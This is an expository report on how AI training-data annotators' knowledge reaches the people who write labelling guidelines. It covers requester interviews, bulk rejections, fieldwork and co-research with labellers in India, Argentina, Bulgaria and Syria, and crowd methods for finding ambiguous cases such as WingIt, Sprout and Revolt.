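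Having colleagues makes her less likely to report the rule. If the fix would save 200 annotators $20 each, it is worth $4,000 to the group, but each would prefer that somebody else report the rule. The possible loss of $600 also matters more to annotators who depend on the work, since it is about 30 weeks' income for someone earning the Venezuelan average. The example leaves out pride in good work and helpfulness, which lead some people to report problems at their own expense.

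### "Good data" and "bad actors"

Many requesters know very little about the people who label their data. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 requesters in the United States, 46 of whom had used Amazon Mechanical Turk. One requester had "no idea" who was doing the tasks, and another thought of the workers as "strangers on the platform". None of the interviewees described an individual worker as good; they talked about good data when the results were satisfactory, and about bad workers, cheats or people trying to "poison the data" when they weren't.

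A requester who blames every disappointing label on a bad worker has little reason to reread the guidelines. Few of the requesters interviewed had given workers a chance to expose problems beforehand. Of those who explained how they estimated the time a task would take, 12 made a rough guess, nine asked colleagues in their lab to try it, and only three ran a formal pilot with workers. Colleagues already know what the project is about, so they may understand an instruction that is unclear to a worker who has only the text.

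To identify careless workers, the requesters relied on indirect signs such as typing speed, patterns in the answers and responses to trick questions. Some treated the most common label as correct and rejected submissions that differed from it. Some workers managed to message requesters. They told one that the attention checks were the work of an "evil genius", and another was in regular contact with a few workers who received disability benefits.

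These interviews are limited evidence about AI companies, because only 14 of the requesters worked on commercial products, and students on a research methods course recruited many of the participants through their own networks. But the interviews suggest that vendors aren't the only cause of the distance between requesters and annotators, since most of these requesters posted tasks themselves.

### Rejecting work in bulk

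When a requester rejects a worker's submission on Mechanical Turk, she loses the payment for that task, and the rejection lowers her approval rating, the share of her past submissions that requesters have accepted. Many requesters use this rating to decide who may do a task. Of the requesters Rothschild and colleagues interviewed, one considered anything above 95% good, another required at least 98%, and a third required 99%.

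A worker with 990 accepted submissions out of 1,000 has a rating of 99%. If a requester then rejects a batch of 50, her rating drops to 94.3%, below all three thresholds. If requesters accept everything she does afterwards, she will need another 150 submissions to get back to 95%, 1,950 to reach 98% and 4,950 to reach 99%. She may have to do very badly paid tasks in the meantime. Rothschild and colleagues cite a campaign against mass rejections by Turkopticon, a project set up to support Mechanical Turk workers. They note that some requesters reject legitimate work to get labels without paying for them.

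Mass rejection can also happen because managers mistake disagreement among annotators for error. *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), based on nine months of fieldwork in China, traces harm to annotators back to clients' demands for very high accuracy. According to Harvey and colleagues, the study found that managers often treated all labels with low agreement as errors and rejected the work of large numbers of annotators without paying them. Harvey and colleagues argue that widespread disagreement is more likely to mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that the items can't be labelled.

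Arithmetic supports their objection. If one annotator in 20 is careless, a group of 100 will contain about five. If 40 of the 100 disagree with the rest, carelessness is an unlikely explanation unless something has changed, such as many of them starting to use the same chatbot. Before rejecting anyone, a manager could check whether the disagreements cluster on one kind of item, as they would if a rule were unclear.

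Rejecting all 40 annotators also removes the people most likely to know what went wrong. When the manager reruns the task without them, agreement may rise even though the guidelines haven't changed, which would make the rejections look justified.

### When task designers receive messages

Some requesters do ask annotators for comments. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 23 people who design annotation tasks, 16 in industry and seven in academia. The study was about warning workers of distressing content, not about faulty guidelines, but it also covered what the designers did with workers' messages.

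Several designers read the workers' messages and found them useful. One had not realised how upsetting a task was until a worker wrote that it had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. Another received emails from workers who said they should have been warned. But one designer had stopped collecting comments, without discussing it with colleagues, in the belief that workers exaggerated their difficulties because they had a form to fill in. Another thought that comments about a task for one product would be no use for the next.

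Forms can also miss the people with the most to report. One designer pointed out that the platform showed its feedback form only at the end of a task, so workers who gave up early never saw it. Another designer adapted a survey tool to show a form when workers tried to leave. Reports about guidelines would have the same gap, because researchers couldn't tell an annotator who quit over a nonsensical instruction from one who got bored.

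Qian and colleagues acknowledge that designers who agree to a long interview about workers' wellbeing probably care about it more than most. The sample is also too small to estimate how many requesters ignore messages. But the interviews do show that a feedback form is of little use unless someone has time to read the answers and thinks they are worth reading.

### Reasons for keeping a distance

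Requesters have legitimate reasons not to talk to every annotator. Guidelines for an unreleased product can reveal what a company is building, and some annotators also work for its competitors. Alamo's non-disclosure agreements covered its clients' identities and details of their models, and the researcher who visited the company had to sign one too. But confidentiality mainly limits what the requester can tell annotators. A vendor can pass an annotator's complaint about a rule to the client without telling the annotator who the client is.

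Reading reports also costs money. Suppose a project has 10,000 annotators, about the size envisaged in one OpenAI contractor document. If each annotator sent one report a week and each report took five minutes to read, reading them all would take 833 hours a week, the work of about 21 full-time employees. Many of the reports would be duplicates or questions that the guidelines already answer, so team leads can reasonably handle some of them. But a lead who answers the same question from 30 people may never tell the requester how many asked it.

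Requesters may also worry about influencing the labels. A researcher who had designed tasks on bias in job advertisements told Qian and colleagues that revealing too much about a study could change people's answers. Another said they kept their wording vague to avoid putting ideas into workers' heads. Coyne raised the same objection to Anthropic's Slack channel. This is a good reason to be careful about replying while labelling is under way, but researchers can still read annotators' reports. Annotators who never get a reply, though, may conclude that nobody is reading them.

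Some requesters pay for a closer relationship. The requesters Miceli and Posada interviewed had all used both platforms and annotation companies, and they agreed that the companies cost more but produced better data. They valued having a stable team and being able to talk directly to its project managers. Alamo's largest client invested in training the company's workers and wrote its instructions with Alamo's project managers and team leaders, but not with the annotators.

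A vendor with a strong record is also in a better position to ask for changes. Semafor's *The hidden army of workers in China influencing how AI is built* describes a programme run by a disabled people's organisation, whose annotators include people who are blind or have limited vision. The programme asked an AI company to supply text that worked with screen readers, which read text aloud. The company agreed, having found the programme's work better than many competitors'. The request was about the format of the data, not the rules for labelling it, but the annotators had an organisation to make it for them and a client that wanted to keep their work.

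## Learning from annotators through fieldwork and co-research

If annotators' reports seldom reach the people who write guidelines, researchers can learn from annotators directly by watching them work, interviewing them, designing something with them, or paying them to run the research. These methods take longer than reading a feedback form, and researchers who think them worthwhile often have a philosophical reason.

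### What position can and cannot teach

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed from the 1970s onwards and partly took from Marx, holds that people low in a hierarchy can see things about it that people higher up miss. It builds on the idea of situated knowledge, that what people know depends partly on their position. The person who writes a guideline sees the rules and, later, a spreadsheet of labels, while an annotator applies the rules to several hundred items under a time limit and has to do something with each item that doesn't fit. She also has more reason to notice a bad rule, because it can get her work rejected.

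The main objection is that someone's position gives her access to evidence but doesn't make her conclusions correct. Annotators in the same job disagree, so they can't all be right, and when they do agree they may share a mistaken private rule. Annotators also can't see everything from their position. For example, no annotator on OpenAI's safety project could have counted the refusals across the whole dataset. Critics add that if all knowledge is situated, it is unclear from what position anyone could judge one standpoint to be better than another.

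Many standpoint theorists accept much of this. They hold that a job doesn't automatically give workers a standpoint, and that workers have to reach one by comparing their experiences and working out what causes them. This is a good reason to bring annotators together, but their conclusions still need checking. An annotator is the best source on how long she had to watch a video, but her claim that a rule is making the model worse needs evidence from outside her job.

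The philosopher Sandra Harding argued for "strong objectivity", in which researchers examine their own position as well as that of the people they study. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) draws on this idea to study labelling. Thirty crowd workers judged whether short texts were fair, highlighted the words that had influenced them, and said which parts of their own background seemed relevant. The workers often expressed uncertainty, and some changed their view. The relevant parts varied from text to text, which a fixed record of age and nationality would miss. The study was qualitative, so it can't show that reflection improved anyone's judgement, but it recorded how people reached their answers.

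Researchers mainly use four methods to learn from annotators. The least familiar is co-research, in which the annotators help set the questions, gather the evidence and interpret it.

| Method | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Habits and unwritten rules that workers no longer notice | Private reasons, and how common a habit is elsewhere |
| Interviews | Reasons, worries and past events | Whatever people forget, take for granted or are afraid to say |
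| Co-design workshops | What workers would change, and where managers disagree | Whether the change would work |
| Co-research | Problems an outsider would not think to ask about | Problems the workers do not consider urgent |

### Six weeks as a labeller in Bangalore

In *Match Made by Humans*, Chandhiramowuli and Chaudhuri studied a Bangalore start-up they call PriceWise, which compares prices between online shops, mostly for North American clients. Its software predicts which listings show the same product, and a team of 30 checks the predictions and looks for matches the software missed. Chandhiramowuli joined the team as an intern for six weeks in 2021, and the researchers also interviewed labellers, managers and developers.

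On the first day, the new intern failed to match any of 20 sample products. Many of the brands weren't sold in India. One shop described a pair of trousers as "Navy" and another as "Dark Blue/Denim", while a handbag was "Milk" on one site and "Snow" on the other. Photographs settled most questions about clothes but not about groceries, because shops used the same picture of a soap wrapper for a pack of three and a pack of six.

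Later, a senior analyst named Rishav rejected the intern's match between two watches of the same brand, model and dial colour because one had a yellow second hand and the other a white one. He explained that ripped jeans also had to have the tear in the same place. Making the mistake made the rule obvious to the intern, but Rishav might not have mentioned second hands if an interviewer had asked how he matched products, because checking them had become routine.

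Observation revealed the rule but couldn't show whether it was a good one. A shop comparing prices might not care about the colour of a second hand. The labellers were poorly placed to judge, because they learned little about what happened to the matches after labelling.

When PriceWise took on a new client, the team tried to match 20 to 50 of the client's products and used the tool's feedback button to record faults in the software's suggestions, such as the wrong pack size. Some labellers thought that team leaders read this feedback, others that engineers used it, and a few that the company just filed it. Only the team's manager could say for certain that engineers used it to adjust the software. The feedback options that Chandhiramowuli and Chaudhuri list all concern the software's suggestions, so the button did not obviously help labellers who wanted to question a matching rule. A monthly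 email also ranked the labellers by speed and errors, with the bottom three in red, so anyone who stopped to question a rule risked dropping down the list.

PriceWise's labellers worked for the same company as its engineers, which makes their uncertainty about the feedback more striking. But the fieldwork covered only one company, during the pandemic. The intern worked from home and followed the team through its group chat, so they had little chance to overhear the conversations in which office workers often compare problems.

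Interviews can cover more companies. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 Indian annotators, most of whom labelled images and video for the car industry, as well as 10 managers of annotation firms in several countries and 12 engineers who relied on labelled data. They found that annotators had to work to the priorities of people higher up. For instance, as soon as annotators could meet a daily target, the firm raised it. An annotator who finds a faster way to apply the guidelines therefore has a reason to keep it to herself.

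Contracts lasted 12 to 18 months on average, so firms regularly risk losing the people who know a client's guidelines best. Six weeks of observation might not have revealed this. However, the researchers found annotators hard to reach and relied on a recruitment agency, and they held the interviews in English. They also worked for Google, so annotators who hoped for a career in AI may have been careful about what they said.

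### Two and a half years in Argentina and Bulgaria

Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Documenting Data Production Processes*, went further and asked annotators to help redesign the documents that record how a dataset is made. Over two and a half years they worked with Alamo, the company in Buenos Aires where workers' concerns hardly ever reached clients, and Action Data, the company in Sofia whose annotators had sorted photos of faces by ethnicity. They held 33 interviews with annotators, managers and clients, then ran five workshops in late 2021.

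When the researchers first visited Alamo in 2019, its records mainly measured workers' performance. The quality department compiled each person's errors into a scoreboard visible to the whole company. The researchers pointed out that this didn't fit Alamo's stated aim of helping its workers develop, and suggested writing documents that explained each project's background and purpose. Alamo's co-founder agreed. An analyst named Nati asked staff what they needed, and the company created a "Wiki" for each project, covering that project's tools, procedures and lessons.

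Some clients liked the Wikis and began to edit them. Alamo's largest client then kept asking for more documentation. One team leader said the company had gone from documenting nothing to documenting everything, and another wondered who she was doing it for. A resource Nati designed for workers was becoming a service to clients, to the workers' detriment. The researchers proposed workshops to refocus on workers, but arranging them took several months, partly because Alamo wanted to decide how many workers could attend, and which ones.

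Thirteen workers and four managers took part in two sessions of two hours each. Some of the workers hadn't known that they could look at other projects' Wikis, and others seldom thought of doing so. They asked for:

- full access to the Wikis, in one central place
- a history of edits, like Wikipedia's
- a glossary to help with technical terms and translation
- graphics or video tutorials in the instructions, with less text.

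The last request fits the experiment by Rädsch and colleagues, in which pictures helped more than longer text. One team leader doubted that automation would help with documentation, because people shared so much knowledge in daily conversation. He suggested recording at least some of it, even if only in a spreadsheet, an email or a chat.

By 2021, workers in Syria, recruited by a partner organisation called Ranua, were doing 90% of Action Data's projects. The company had also drafted three forms: one to agree the scope of a project, one to describe the dataset and one to review problems afterwards. Managers completed them in English, which most of the Syrian workers didn't speak. Ranua translated the labelling instructions into Arabic.

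In one exercise, three researchers from a Nordic university imagined that they were annotators and wrote down what they would need to know. They were real clients of Action Data, and the Syrian workers had labelled thermal video of a harbour for them because they wanted to build a system that would raise the alarm if someone fell into the water. Their questions covered the types of label, unusual cases, the form of the results and how precise the labels had to be. The annotators then added questions the clients had missed, about how much they would earn and whether the data could harm the people in it or distress the annotators who had to look at it.

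The clients predicted fairly well which parts of the guidelines would raise questions. But they were unusually willing clients, and naming "unusual cases" as a topic is much easier than thinking of the cases themselves. A requester could still try the same exercise in an afternoon before sending out work.

The Syrian workers wanted to help write the instructions and to have a way to send comments to clients. One said that "communication and feedback should be the highest priorities", because annotators spent time and effort adapting whenever communication failed. They also asked for a difficulty rating for each project and advance notice of what would lead to a rejection.

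Alamo's managers repeatedly refused to invite one of the company's clients to the workshops. They also turned down a third session for workers alone, citing scheduling problems. When workers asked to see complete Wikis, the managers said the information was sensitive and clients often wanted it restricted. Action Data had closed its project database to annotators for similar reasons. Confidentiality reasonably explains why the documents were restricted, but it is a weaker reason for keeping out a client, who already knew about its own project.

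Action Data did allow a session without managers or clients. The researchers had planned to discuss documentation, but the workers mainly wanted to talk about earning a living wage. Managers divided each project's fee equally among the team, however much each person had done, and workers had no say in the size of the team. Alamo's workers said less about pay, perhaps because they had fixed salaries, but they also never had a session without their managers.

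Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that the companies influenced whom they could meet and what they could see. They didn't test whether better documents led to better labels. The study is good evidence of what annotators want to know and to tell clients, but it doesn't list the bad rules they found.

### Workers as researchers

In 1880, Karl Marx invited French workers to answer 100 questions about their conditions. He believed that "they alone can describe with full knowledge the misfortunes from which they suffer", a line quoted in *Our Methodology* by the Data Workers' Inquiry. This international project revives the idea for people who work on AI data, but its participants choose the questions as well as answering them.

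*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four-step method called Workers' Inquiry as a Research Methodology.

1. The organisers recruit data workers who are already involved in a union, works council or other form of organising, largely through contacts they have built up over years. They discuss the risks with each person and agree on 50 to 70 hours of work over two to three months. The pay is €35 an hour, about what a new researcher earns at a German university.
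2. Each worker receives training in research methods and an adviser, chosen partly for a shared language. The worker settles on a question and interviews or surveys colleagues, with a budget to pay them.
3. The worker analyses the results and chooses how to present them, for example as a report, a comic, a podcast or a film. Local lawyers check each work before publication.
4. The organisers publish the work online under the worker's name or anonymously, and support any campaign that follows. The worker remains its author and owner, and a Creative Commons licence lets others reuse it with credit.

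Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers from ten countries produced 21 works this way. Three of them moderated Facebook and Instagram posts in Germany for the outsourcing company Telus Digital. They adapted Marx's questionnaire and used it to interview colleagues for a podcast. They had signed strict non-disclosure agreements but named both Telus and Meta. To protect the speakers, they used pseudonyms, distorted the voices and recorded in German, because their accents in English might have identified them. One of the organisers later read a letter with their demands at a hearing of the European Parliament.

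Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who works for several platforms from Colombia, made an animated film. Throughout the production, she consulted other workers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, and together they decided not to name the platforms. She already belonged to such a group, whose trust an outside researcher would need time to earn.

Very little of the project seems to concern guidelines. Its website now lists 24 inquiries, and none of the one-line descriptions mentions labelling instructions. The closest are a film by Yasser Yousef Alrayes about inadequate training in Syria and a video by a Brazilian worker, Ruba, about strict quality management and "non-transparent rules". Most of the others are about low pay, insecure work, psychological harm or union organising, and many of their authors moderate content instead of labelling data. Some of the works may cover instructions in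 more detail than their descriptions show.

The organisers want research that builds workers' power in the workplace, which helps to explain this. A worker who is free to choose a question will probably start with wages or trauma before an ambiguous label. Non-disclosure agreements may matter too. Describing a client's rule in detail could breach one more obviously than describing pay, and the rule might reveal which project the worker was on. The lack of complaints about guidelines is therefore weak evidence that the guidelines are sound.

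Participants didn't always share the organisers' politics. One supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialism, which led the organisers to ask whether they had assumed workers all think alike. Miceli and colleagues also describe how hard it is to edit a worker's account for clarity without changing what the worker wanted to say.

### When annotators can change the categories

Co-research can also include writing the guidelines. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, wanted to build a dataset of news stories about gender-related violence, with labels for harmful reporting, such as blaming the victim, and for good practice. Existing guides for journalists disagree on basic points. Some news organisations name victims to honour their memory, while Korean media usually withhold names to protect the family's privacy. The researchers therefore invited activists,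 journalists and academics to help write the categories, and 79 people from 35 countries took part between December 2024 and October 2025.

At the first workshop, 50 participants labelled articles in small groups using a draft list of categories in English, Spanish and Portuguese. They pointed out that photographs could be as harmful as text, so the researchers added images to the task. They also proposed a category for passive sentences that excuse the perpetrator, which are common in Spanish-language coverage. Another fault came from translating "passionate outburst", the English list's example of sensational language, as "crimen pasional", a phrase that people have long used to excuse such murders.

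In one group, the facilitator showed an article that the organisers had already labelled, and participants found as many as six other problems in it. This is good evidence that people can find gaps in guidelines when they know the subject and have permission to change the categories. In both respects, the participants were more like the programmers who screened SWE-bench than like ordinary crowd workers.

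The participants couldn't agree on one list for the whole world. For example, they disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, because countries have different norms for documenting crimes. The researchers then held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 participants, and English, with 14. They aimed for a "tactical consensus", their term for a practical agreement that a group negotiates for one technical purpose in one context. The group can then give a dataset the fixed list of categories it needs without agreeing that the list would be right everywhere.

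This worked better in Spanish. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America, and the organisers grouped them by country or region. One group discussed how the phrase "machete blows" carries a stigma in the Caribbean, and the researchers refined the category for language that marks people as outsiders. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya. They could explain their countries' differences to each other, but they seldom had enough in common to use those differences to change the categories.

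The groups' decisions became part of the guidelines, whereas those made in Action Data's "alignment meetings" went unrecorded. A consensus can still be wrong, particularly among people who think alike, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. The participants also had some of what Coyne calls authority, because the researchers wanted them to help decide what counted as harmful. A company that wants annotators to apply its own policy would have less reason to let them change the categories.

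After the workshops, 28 participants labelled an average of 15.5 articles each on their own, or about 430 in total, whereas OpenAI's early summarisation project used 60,000 comparisons. Participants received $60 for a follow-up workshop and its preparatory meeting, or $100 if they led a group. Those who continued received another $40, and those who labelled at least five articles received a further $50 to $150. The organisers note that a small team could have defined the task itself and had a platform finish the labelling in a week, while their approach took months. For a large dataset, it would make more sense to write the guidelines in such workshops and have other people do most of the labelling.

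### Following experts' knowledge into a model

A researcher can also watch the people who receive the knowledge. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), Szymanski spent 12 weeks with a team at an American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. She observed 70.8 hours of work and interviewed the three developers, the main person they reported to at the university's teaching centre, and several of the centre's consultants, who were the experts.

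The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but this would have put lecturers' privacy at risk. They staged some conversations instead, but these were too few and needed too much editing. They then built a simulated lecturer that asked questions in writing, and 18 experts produced more than 130 conversations with it. This still wasn't enough to train the model, so the team generated 1,000 artificial conversations in the same style. Nobody had time to evaluate these directly before training. Each step was a sensible response to a practical problem, but together the steps left the experts with less and less direct influence on what the model learned.

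The team also wanted another language model to grade the chatbot's answers, and asked experts to improve the grading criteria. The developers wrote a first draft from online advice about good teaching. Two experts then attended each of three 90-minute workshops, where they reviewed the draft, compared the grader's scores with their own judgements and tried the chatbot.

Several experts found the task confusing. They knew what a good answer about teaching looked like, but had to keep reminding themselves to judge the criteria and not the chatbot. One wanted to see the criteria beforehand. When experts disagreed with the grader's scores, they tried to clarify the wording, but their edits stayed small because they couldn't rerun the grader to see if a change had helped. One expert suggested making changes live and watching how the scores moved, which would have let the experts test a criterion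 much as programmers test code.

The developers then asked experts to score the chatbot's answers with the finished criteria. This was so tedious that the developers took over, believing they had learned how the experts would judge. They also gave less weight to criteria on which nearly every answer scored perfectly, since these didn't help to compare models. This makes sense for a comparison, but such criteria may still be needed to catch a later model that fails them.

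On a questionnaire, the developers could truthfully have said that experts helped write the criteria. By watching the process, Szymanski and colleagues could see how limited that help was and why. But they studied only one small team, and Szymanski was a member of it, with her own experience of evaluating language models. The developers also knew she was studying them.

The experts had mixed feelings about sharing what they knew. They trusted the university and would have been less comfortable helping a company. One described giving the simulated lecturer "all my tips and tricks" even though it was, in a sense, meant to take over the job. Unlike participants in the Data Workers' Inquiry, the experts didn't own the result. A professional with this worry might hold back the most useful advice, and the developers would have no way to tell.

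### Selection, cost and risk

Having few participants is less of a problem for finding a flaw than for estimating how many annotators have noticed it. If 5% of a project's annotators have noticed a flaw and would mention it if asked, a workshop of 13 randomly chosen annotators has a 49% chance of including at least one of them, and a workshop of 25 has a 72% chance. One clear report can be enough to identify the flaw, because the requester can then check the rule against the data. But if three of the 13 mention the flaw, the true share of annotators who have noticed it could plausibly be from 5% to 54%.

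How researchers choose participants can matter more than how many they choose. If managers pick the 13 and favour people who rarely complain, perhaps only 1% of those they would consider are willing to mention the flaw, and the chance of hearing about it falls to 12%. The Data Workers' Inquiry has the opposite bias because it chooses people who organise their colleagues, and they probably have more grievances than average and more practice in expressing them. It chooses them partly for their safety, since they are more likely to know how to deal with an employer's reaction. A requester could reduce both biases by drawing names at random from everyone on the project and paying participants for their time.

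Paying participants is often cheap. At €15 an hour, participant pay for the two Alamo workshops would have been €1,020 if all 17 people attended throughout. Hourly pay for the Inquiry's 25 workers comes to between €43,750 and €61,250, not counting advisers, lawyers, illustrators and payments to interviewees. The largest expense is probably the researchers' time, especially in a study lasting years. A requester with a narrower question, such as which rules cause the most trouble, could learn a lot from a few hours with a dozen annotators.

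Taking part can also harm people. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former content moderator in Kenya, interviewed migrant women about gender-based violence for the Inquiry and found revisiting their stories retraumatising. The organisers brought in a trauma therapist for her and the other participants. Research on labelling rules would usually be less distressing, but participants could still lose their jobs or face legal action for revealing confidential instructions. University researchers can disguise names and pay for legal advice, but they can't release an annotator from a non-disclosure agreement. A requester can reduce that risk by giving annotators written permission to discuss its guidelines and asking the vendor to do the same.

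## Asking annotators to find unclear cases before labelling starts

A requester can find some flaws without months of fieldwork by having annotators try out a draft of the guidelines. Teams that build datasets for research have traditionally done this in small groups, and computer scientists have since designed quicker versions for crowd platforms.

### Label, discuss, revise, repeat

*In Search of Ambiguity* describes the traditional cycle for refining guidelines, as used by the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets. Trusted annotators label part of the data using draft guidelines. They discuss the disagreements and odd cases, agree how to settle them, update the guidelines and then label another batch. The Consortium also turns common unclear cases into a decision tree, so annotators can choose a label by answering a series of questions.

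*Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for a project on Chinese court decisions, explains that a pilot round is meant to find rules that need work and labels that people often dispute, rather than to produce usable data. If agreement is too low after new annotators join, researchers usually choose between retraining them and revising the guidelines. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) favours revision.

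For *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators with teaching experience worked through batches of 114, 114 and 228 examples. After each batch, they discussed their disagreements and updated the guidelines. Agreement on what to highlight in a comment rose markedly after they rewrote that part of the guidelines. But the same two people had discussed the rule before applying it, so they may have relied partly on their conversations rather than only on the new text.

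Guidelines face a harder test when new annotators use them. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) replaced its labels with factual questions after three readers disagreed about where one label ended and the next began. One question was whether a court ruling identifies a lawyer's statement as wrong. Each label was then derived from the answers. Two new annotators reached the same label for 6 of 10 rulings, a kappa of 0.42. The sample is tiny, but the careful rewrite evidently still left plenty of room for disagreement.

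In a preregistered experiment, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared an original codebook with one that had clearer rules and examples. Ten crowd workers used the original and 12 used the improved version to label the same 20 texts. Those with the improved version agreed more with each other and with the researchers' own coders. This is decent evidence that a clearer codebook helps people who weren't involved in writing it, though the task was very small.

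Researchers can also conclude too quickly that a pilot has removed the ambiguity. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to find missing rules, then had five people label each item. All five labels differed for only about 1% of items, which the paper presents as a sign that unclear guidelines weren't the main cause of the remaining disagreement. But an unclear rule often leaves two plausible labels, and five people choosing between them can't all give different answers.

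A pilot of this size will also miss rare cases. A kind of case that makes up 1% of the data has a 39% chance of appearing among 50 randomly chosen items. At 0.1%, the chance is 5%, and even the 456 examples in the English learners' pilot would have only a 37% chance of including such a case.

### Searching for unclear cases

For *In Search of Ambiguity*, Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease therefore asked workers on Mechanical Turk to look for unclear cases. Their workflow has three stages.

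1. **Find.** Workers read a draft question, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and see one unclear example, such as a toy dog. They search Google Images for a different kind of unclear case, upload it and add a short tag naming the problem.
2. **Resolve.** The requester selects some of these cases and marks each as a yes or a no. The software adds them to the instructions.
3. **Label.** Workers label a sample using the new instructions. If the results aren't good enough, the requester repeats the first two stages.

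To test the first stage, the researchers collected one example each from 30 workers. Fifteen couldn't see each other's examples, and the other 15 could see all the earlier ones. Nine of the first group's examples and 14 of the second group's were plausible. After removing duplicates and cases unlikely to confuse anyone, the researchers had four useful kinds of ambiguity from the first group and five from the second. Seeing other people's examples clearly helped workers understand the task, but a difference of one is too small to show that it helped them find more useful kinds of ambiguity.

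Some finds surprised the researchers. One worker submitted a photograph of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", which the researchers learned is a term for small breeds. Another sent a photograph of a man. The researchers took it for spam until they realised he was a reality television star known as Dog the Bounty Hunter.

They then tested whether the unclear cases improved labelling. They wrote three questions and gave each two possible meanings. For example, one imaginary requester wanted only dogs, while another, who was training a model to avoid animals, also wanted wolves and foxes. Nine workers labelled each of 40 images under each set of instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

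| Question and what the requester wanted | No examples | Random examples | Unclear images | Tags only | Tags and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog: animals that resemble dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: statues, cartoons, toys | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
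| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Random examples are the fairest comparison, since any requester can add a few. Tags raised accuracy over random examples by 24.6 percentage points when "dog" included wolves, and by 20 when "fake dog" meant a similar animal. The gains were only 1.5 points for statues and cartoons and 0.9 for children's toys, which most workers had already understood. For children's toys, unclear images without tags led to slightly lower accuracy than random examples. Adding images to the tags made no consistent difference.

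The method was therefore most useful when the requester wanted something that workers wouldn't expect. Majority voting could not replace it, because with random examples, the majority of nine workers tended to be wrong about the unclear images on both of the tasks with the largest gains.

Rulings also helped annotators label closely related cases. In the task that included wolves, the instructions excluded robot dogs but didn't mention stuffed toys, yet accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22.2% with random examples to 100% with tags. But accuracy fell from 82.2% to 80% on another group of unclear images that the examples didn't cover.

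These gains are probably larger than a requester would see across a whole dataset, because the researchers filled the test with difficult images, some found by workers. If unclear images made up 5% of a dataset and accuracy on them rose from 40% to 90%, overall accuracy would rise by only 2.5 points. The researchers also acted as the requester themselves, and their samples were too small for tests of statistical significance.

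### Who settles the unclear cases

In the dog experiment, the requester made every ruling. Manam and Quinn (2018), in *WingIt*, tested whether workers could resolve ambiguities without the requester. They wrote 34 web search tasks containing 65 deliberate ambiguities, such as a request for the release date of "the Harry Potter movie" without specifying which one. A worker who noticed a problem could either ask a question and propose an answer to it, or edit the instructions to include a proposed answer. Workers use the system during the task, not before it, but the results are relevant to any method that relies on workers to repair instructions.

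In some versions, the requester confirmed or corrected the proposal within about three minutes. In others, the worker carried on with a guess, which became part of the instructions for everyone else unless the requester later overruled it.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Planted ambiguities that workers guessed |
|---|---|---|
| No way to ask | 39.2% | not given |
| Ask and guess | 41.2% | 13 of 65 |
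| Edit and guess | 40.2% | 10 of 65 |
| Ask and wait for the requester | 62.7% | 25 of 65 |
| Edit and wait for the requester | 63.7% | 24 of 65 |

According to Manam and Quinn, workers noticed most of the ambiguities but often couldn't tell which answer the requester wanted. For instance, when a task asked for the price of an iPhone without naming a currency, workers in the United States answered in dollars and those in India in rupees. Letting workers guess what the requester meant brought no significant improvement, because wrong guesses misled later workers and cancelled out the benefit of the right ones. Waiting for the requester to clarify raised the median time per task from 136 to 173 seconds, a modest increase given how many more answers were correct.

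*Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) combines workers' suggestions with the requester's decisions before the main labelling starts. Workers first label a sample, and software picks out the items on which they disagree. Other workers decide whether each item could have more than one correct answer under the current instructions. If so, they write a rule for it; if not, they turn it into a test question. The software groups similar problems and shows them to the requester, who rewrites the instructions. The software keeps the workers' descriptions of the problems, such as "is a toy bird", but discards the answers they proposed.

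Eleven students used Sprout for one task and sorted examples by themselves for another. They had 18 minutes to improve each set of instructions, and most preferred Sprout. Two experts rated the instructions without knowing which had been written with Sprout. On a five-point scale, they rated the Sprout instructions about 1.2 points higher for a task about cars, but no higher for one about travel websites. The difference for cars could easily be due to chance. Bragg and colleagues couldn't measure whether the instructions led to more accurate labels, because each student had a different idea of what should count.

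Workers' suggestions can also influence what a requester decides to ask for. One student wanted to sort examples alone first to avoid being biased by the workers. This makes sense if the labels are meant to extend the requester's own judgement, but less so if the workers know something the requester doesn't. Collecting suggestions from three workers for each of 300 images cost only $45, at five cents per suggestion.

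*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) puts off the decision about unclear cases until after labelling. Workers label images, explain their choices where they disagree, and use each other's explanations to sort the disputed images into categories. A requester can then change the label of a whole category at once. This suits someone who won't know what counts as a dog, for example, until they have seen the data. But Bragg and colleagues argue that it would be too expensive for large datasets, because workers have to explain and categorise every disputed item. They also note that the evaluation used simulated requesters. *In Search of Ambiguity* reports that explanations alone did not make the labels more accurate.

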